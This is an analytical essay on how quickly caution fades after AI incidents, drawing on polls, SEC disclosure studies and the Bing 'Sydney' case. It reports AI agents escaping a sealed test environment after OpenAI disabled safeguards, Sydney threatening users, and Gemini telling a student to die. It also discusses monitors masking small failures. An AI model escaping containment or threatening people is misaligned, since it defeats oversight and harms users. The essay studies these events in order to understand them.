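A poll can show the effect of the breach only if the pollster asked the same question before and after it, because small differences in wording matter. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and notes that 37% of people chose the middle answer when Pew Research Center offered one, which left fewer to give a positive view.

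The Quinnipiac University Poll comes closest to a clean comparison. In its March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In its September report of the same name, the figure was 53%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 4.7 points, so worry may have fallen a little, held steady or risen a little between the two polls.

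A second series, which starts in March 2026, tracks the share of respondents who say AI is having a negative impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports 39% for September, up from 36% in August and the highest so far. That rise is also small enough to be chance.

Other pollsters' results all predate OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on 21 July, so they can't show whether opinion changed afterwards. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two survey waves, the second of which ended on 19 July. A yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup did those interviews in May. Pew published its latest figures on 16 September but collected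 them in June.

| Survey and answer | Before 21 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative impact on society | No higher than 39% since March | 36% (August), 39% (September) |
| Annenberg: negative impact on the US over ten years | 41.9% (February–March), 39.5% (June–July) | None |
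| Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (May 2026) | None |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% (June 2026) | None |

YouGov described a sharper change in its report on a poll of 18–21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The poll may have caught the same September rise as Reuters/Ipsos. But YouGov recruits people who sign up to take surveys, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. Together, the polls suggest that general worry about AI held steady or rose by a few points after the breach.

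The breach may have had little effect because most people have a different kind of danger in mind. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

People may also react more to problems near home, such as higher electricity bills, than to a break-in at a software company. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, a much larger change than any poll found after the breach. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 72% of opponents objected to the electricity costs and 64% to the water use.

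### Why the polls give no half-life

Researchers need a clear rise in worry before they can measure how fast it fades. If the breach raised worry from 36% to 39%, fading by half would mean a drop of 1.5 points. Each poll would need more than 8,000 respondents to detect a drop that small, but Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277.

Worry could also have risen and fallen between polls. If the breach raised it by four points and the effect halved every three months, about 2.4 points would have remained by late September, which is consistent with Quinnipiac's figures.

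New incidents and other AI news make the problem worse. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within weeks of the breach, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare case in September. An OpenAI model reached a public chatbot on 20 September, the day the Reuters/Ipsos poll ended. In that poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development. A rise in September could be a reaction to any of these events or reports.

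Frequent incidents can make worry look permanent even when people forget quickly. Suppose an incident happens every month, each adds the same amount of worry, and half of that worry fades in three months. By the formula for repeated shocks in the levee models, worry just before each new incident settles at nearly four times what a single incident adds. A pollster would see high, steady worry and might conclude that nobody was forgetting.

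Researchers could measure the half-life only if the incidents stopped for several months while polling continued. That may soon be possible. Epoch AI's March edition of *Polling on AI usage* (2026) covered how people use AI, so it provides no baseline for worry. The October edition also covered how people feel about AI, and it begins a monthly series that will repeat the same core questions. A third wave of Annenberg's survey could be even better, because Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both earlier waves and could compare each person's new answer with the one they gave just before the breach.

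### What companies tell investors

Investors can only discount an incident they know about, and company filings rarely mention one. Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving 21 listed companies from the AI Incident Database. They searched each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, from the 12 months after each incident.

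| Most specific thing in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about that technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even among the 278 general warnings, only 84 matched both the technology and the harm. Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with its self-driving car unit, Cruise.

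The timing suggests that companies left these incidents out from the start rather than forgetting them. Companies disclosed seven incidents in some form, about three of them within six months of the incident and all seven within 12 months. Extending the search to two years finds no more, whereas companies that were merely slow to disclose would have added some in the second year.

A company that leaves an incident out may not be hiding it, since the law does not require companies to report events too small to matter to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search earnings calls or press releases. But anyone who relied only on the filings would miss nearly all these incidents.

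*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined 1,901 incidents and found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for about half of them. This figure is very different from the smaller study's, but the two are compatible because the smaller study looked for the event itself and the larger one looked for the type of risk.

In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of harm in filings both before and after the incident, so Allmendinger and colleagues count it as covered. Chincholikar and Chawla would count such a warning as general unless a filing described the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues also looked for reports of the incidents themselves and found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901, or 1.7%, close to the 1.3% in the smaller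 study.

The larger study uses three incident databases instead of one and includes foreign companies that file with the SEC. It sorts harms into 24 types and counts a filing only if it matches the incident's type. The smaller study counts a general warning that matches either the technology or the harm, which helps explain why it found some related language for over 90% of incidents.

In the larger study, companies had already disclosed the relevant risk type before 852 of the incidents, and by the next regular filing they had dropped it in only seven cases. But they rarely updated the warnings in response to incidents. Of the 845 incidents for which the warning stayed in place, 378 were followed by no change to the wording and 368 by changes that added nothing about the risk. Only 23 led to a revision that mentioned the product, the harm or something else specific to the incident. Like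 the Underground's smoking ban, a warning can stay in place for years, but its presence doesn't show whether anyone acts on it.

The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. That could mean companies are learning, or that they now list every AI risk they can think of. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' cybersecurity warnings became less closely related to later breaches after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were exposed to it.

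British annual reports describe actual harm from AI just as rarely. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found only five such passages, in four reports.

None of this measures how investors react. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have sensibly allowed for the risk in advance, or the familiar warning may have made the incident seem routine. Neither explanation shows how quickly investors forget an incident. A share price that recovers afterward is also poor evidence of forgetting, because investors may have learned that the damage was small.

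Both studies leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data than any listed company except Alphabet. They also rely on incidents that became public, so they include few near-misses that only the companies noticed.

### Sydney, nearly four years later

One famous AI near-miss involved the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users discovered that its internal name was Sydney. In long conversations, it threatened some users and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Nobody suffered serious harm, but Microsoft had released a system whose behaviour it had not foreseen and could not fully control.

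Microsoft responded within days by limiting users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. It raised the limits to six and 60 four days later, and to 30 and 300 by June. The increases may show that Microsoft had lost most of its caution within four months. But it was also adjusting the chatbot during that time, so it may instead have learned enough to justify raising the limits.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that Sydney lost its force as a warning because it was patched and joked about. The patch hid the behaviour without anyone having to explain why it had occurred, and the jokes turned a chatbot that threatened people into a comic character. In Dillon and Tinsley's terms, both encouraged people to see a "resilient" near-miss, one that the system had withstood.

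The argument is persuasive about the patch but less so about the jokes. A lullaby on Simeulue preserved a tsunami warning for 97 years, so a lesson can survive in an entertaining form. But Sydney's story, unlike the lullaby, contained no instruction, so people can remember that a chatbot declared its love for a journalist without learning what a company should do before it releases another one.

It is also difficult to show that Sydney ever made the wider public more cautious. According to Semafor, attitudes to AI improved for two years before turning more negative in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey. The improvement could mean that people forgot Sydney, but many of them started using AI over the same period and found it helpful, which could explain it too. Estimating a half-life would require asking the same people about Sydney in 2023 and again later, and no pollster seems to have done that.

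### Whether warning shots lead to action

Sydney is one case in a wider dispute about "warning shots", smaller accidents that reveal a danger before it causes a catastrophe. Some people expect a warning shot to make governments and companies act in time, while others expect them to explain it away.

Optimists can point out that many people worry about AI but few treat it as a priority, so an event could quickly make it one. In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it in their top two. The magazine's commentators argued that opinion can move fast once a theoretical danger becomes real, though one of them worried that this would take a crisis. Two earlier accidents lend this some support. American utilities founded INPO within months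 of Three Mile Island, and the crash of TWA 514 led to a national system for reporting near-misses.

Pessimists doubt that any event will be clear enough to prompt action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a fire alarm works because it lets everyone leave the building without looking foolish. He expected no advance in AI to give people the same shared permission to act. His essay was about AI progress, but a near-miss has the same weakness, because anyone who prefers to carry on can say that the safeguards held. NASA's managers drew comfort from foam strikes in this way, and Babcock & Wilcox did not warn its customers after nine relief valves stuck open.

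The events of 2026 offer some support to each side. The organisations most directly involved responded quickly to the warning. Within three months of the disclosure, OpenAI had paused training twice and rebuilt its test environment, the European AI Office had sent formal questions, and US agencies had published practices for handling escapes. Legislators were much slower. The US practices are voluntary, and at the end of November no federal law clearly required a company to report an escape.

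It did so without a large jump in public worry, which neither side's argument predicts. Perhaps the public was already worried enough. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and in a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. If so, the effect of a warning shot may depend less on how many people it frightens than on whether someone with power over the company uses it. Allmendinger and colleagues reach a similar view from older cases. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition after an expensive privacy settlement. In each case the pressure came from regulators, courts or the press.

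The dispute will probably remain unsettled, because people can always dismiss an incident that prompted no action as too small, and say that one that did prompt action was a disaster rather than a warning. Under a fairer test, both sides would say in advance what kind of incident they mean and what action they expect within a year.

### An estimate for AI

The figures in this table are estimates, calculated from half-lives for floods, factories and spaceflight as if caution after an AI incident faded at the same rate. The last two columns show how much of the extra caution from a single incident would remain.

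| Group | Half-life | Basis | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, low | 1.6 years | Flood insurance after hurricanes (Kousky) | 65% | 27% |
| Public, middle | 2.5 years | How long new flood policies last | 76% | 44% |
| Public, high | 5.6 years | Gallagher's nine-year effect, if his data were noisy | 88% | 69% |
| Regulator, low | 2.5 years | Same as the public | 76% | 44% |
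| Regulator, middle | 5 years | NASA's first cost target after Challenger | 87% | 66% |
| Regulator, high | 10 years | Return of shuttle control to Johnson | 93% | 81% |
| Company, low | 2.4 months | Liberty shipyards (disputed) | 3% | Almost none |
| Company, middle | 17 months | Lockheed's aircraft production | 61% | 23% |
| Company, high | 5 years | NASA's first cost target after Challenger | 87% | 66% |

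The low figure for the public assumes that the rise Kousky found had shrunk from 7.2% to 2% by the third year. Nobody has measured a half-life for a regulator, so the low figure for regulators assumes that officials lose interest as fast as voters do. The other two are based on NASA, which is not a regulator but is a government agency. They assume that NASA had lost half of its caution when it began to undo its reforms, or when it reversed a major one.

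The range for companies is too wide to rule out much, and its two lower figures measure production skill rather than caution. For lessons held only in staff's memory and habits, a half-life of one to two years seems a reasonable guess.

AI incidents have come repeatedly, so the repeated-shock formula is more relevant than the decay of one event. The next table uses the middle half-lives and assumes that incidents of equal size keep arriving at a fixed interval until caution rises and falls in a steady pattern. It shows how much caution would remain just before each new incident, as a multiple of the caution one incident adds.

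| Time between incidents | Public | Regulator | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 43 | 86 | 24 |
| One year | 3.1 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Three years | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Ten years | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The first row cannot be right, because worry has a ceiling and people get used to bad news. There is already some sign of this in the polls. With a half-life of 2.5 years, hardly any worry would fade in two months, so four well-known incidents that each added one point would have raised worry by almost four points by late September. Quinnipiac's figures are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about three points, so either each incident added less than a point or the later ones added less than the first.

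The other rows are more useful. If serious incidents come every year, a company with a half-life of 17 months stays cautious with no special effort. After three years without one, it has less than a third of the caution that one incident creates. Forgetting would therefore be most dangerous after a quiet period, when it would also be easiest to argue that the problem had gone away.

### Safeguards that hide small failures

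Better safeguards could produce such a quiet period without removing the underlying danger, which would be a levee effect. Filters and monitors would stop small failures, so people would see fewer of them and give AI systems more access and responsibility. A rare failure that got past the safeguards would then do more harm.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect on memory might be. A company's agents have a small escape every month, which adds one unit of caution, and a severe one every two years, which adds ten. If caution has a half-life of one year, it would be about 20 units just before a severe escape, nearly 17 of them from the small escapes. If a new system stopped every small escape before anyone noticed, caution would drop to about three units.

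OpenAI had switched off safeguards inside its sealed test environment, so they could not limit the damage when the agents got out. In that respect, the environment resembled a levee. But OpenAI switched them off for the test, so this was not simply a case of people feeling too safe.

The evidence for a levee effect among the general public, in which people rely on AI more because they feel safer, is weak. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, but the share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time hardly changed and was only 21% in March. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in early 2026 to 16% in the summer.

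AI companies can also avoid the effect more easily than a town can, because a monitor that stops an agent can record what the agent tried to do, while people behind a levee don't see the flood it holds back. Those records can serve as reminders, as OpenAI's attacks on its own test environment may, but only if staff read them.

### How far the comparison with floods holds

AI systems change within months, and each change can remove safeguards against old failures. Suppose a company introduces a new model every four months and loses 10% of its remaining safeguards each time. After a year it would have 73% of them, and after a little over two years it would have half. If it lost 30% each time, half would be gone in less than eight months. On these assumptions, careful handovers between models would do more to preserve a lesson than reminding staff of the original incident.

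Rapid change also makes some old lessons obsolete. A rule that suits one model may be pointless for its successor, so a company that drops it has not necessarily forgotten anything. Flood studies rarely have to deal with this, because high ground remains safer from one flood to the next.

AI incidents also recur much faster than great floods. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents were rising by 50% a year. Frequent incidents should keep memory fresh, but they can also make near-misses seem normal, as foam strikes did at NASA. Flood research offers little guidance on which effect will be stronger, because few towns flood that often.

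Staff turnover may make an AI company forget an incident sooner than the industry does, because witnesses who move to another AI company take their memories with them. The effect depends on who leaves. If worried employees who witnessed an incident leave at 30% a year, for example, half of them are gone in less than two years, compared with about three years at 20%. Reuters reported that a researcher left Anthropic in September over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity. If such researchers leave the industry instead of joining another AI company, their concerns leave with them. Confidentiality agreements may also stop people from describing what they saw.

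Competition probably shortens a company's memory the most. A Czech village that built on higher ground lost some convenience but no customers to a village by the river, whereas an AI company that delays a model to repeat an old safety check may lose customers to a rival that skips it. The pressure is weaker after an incident that affects several companies, as in the summer of 2026, because they all have reason to slow down together. It grows again as soon as one of them decides that the danger has passed. The others may then have to choose between caution and their market position, even if they remember the incident well.
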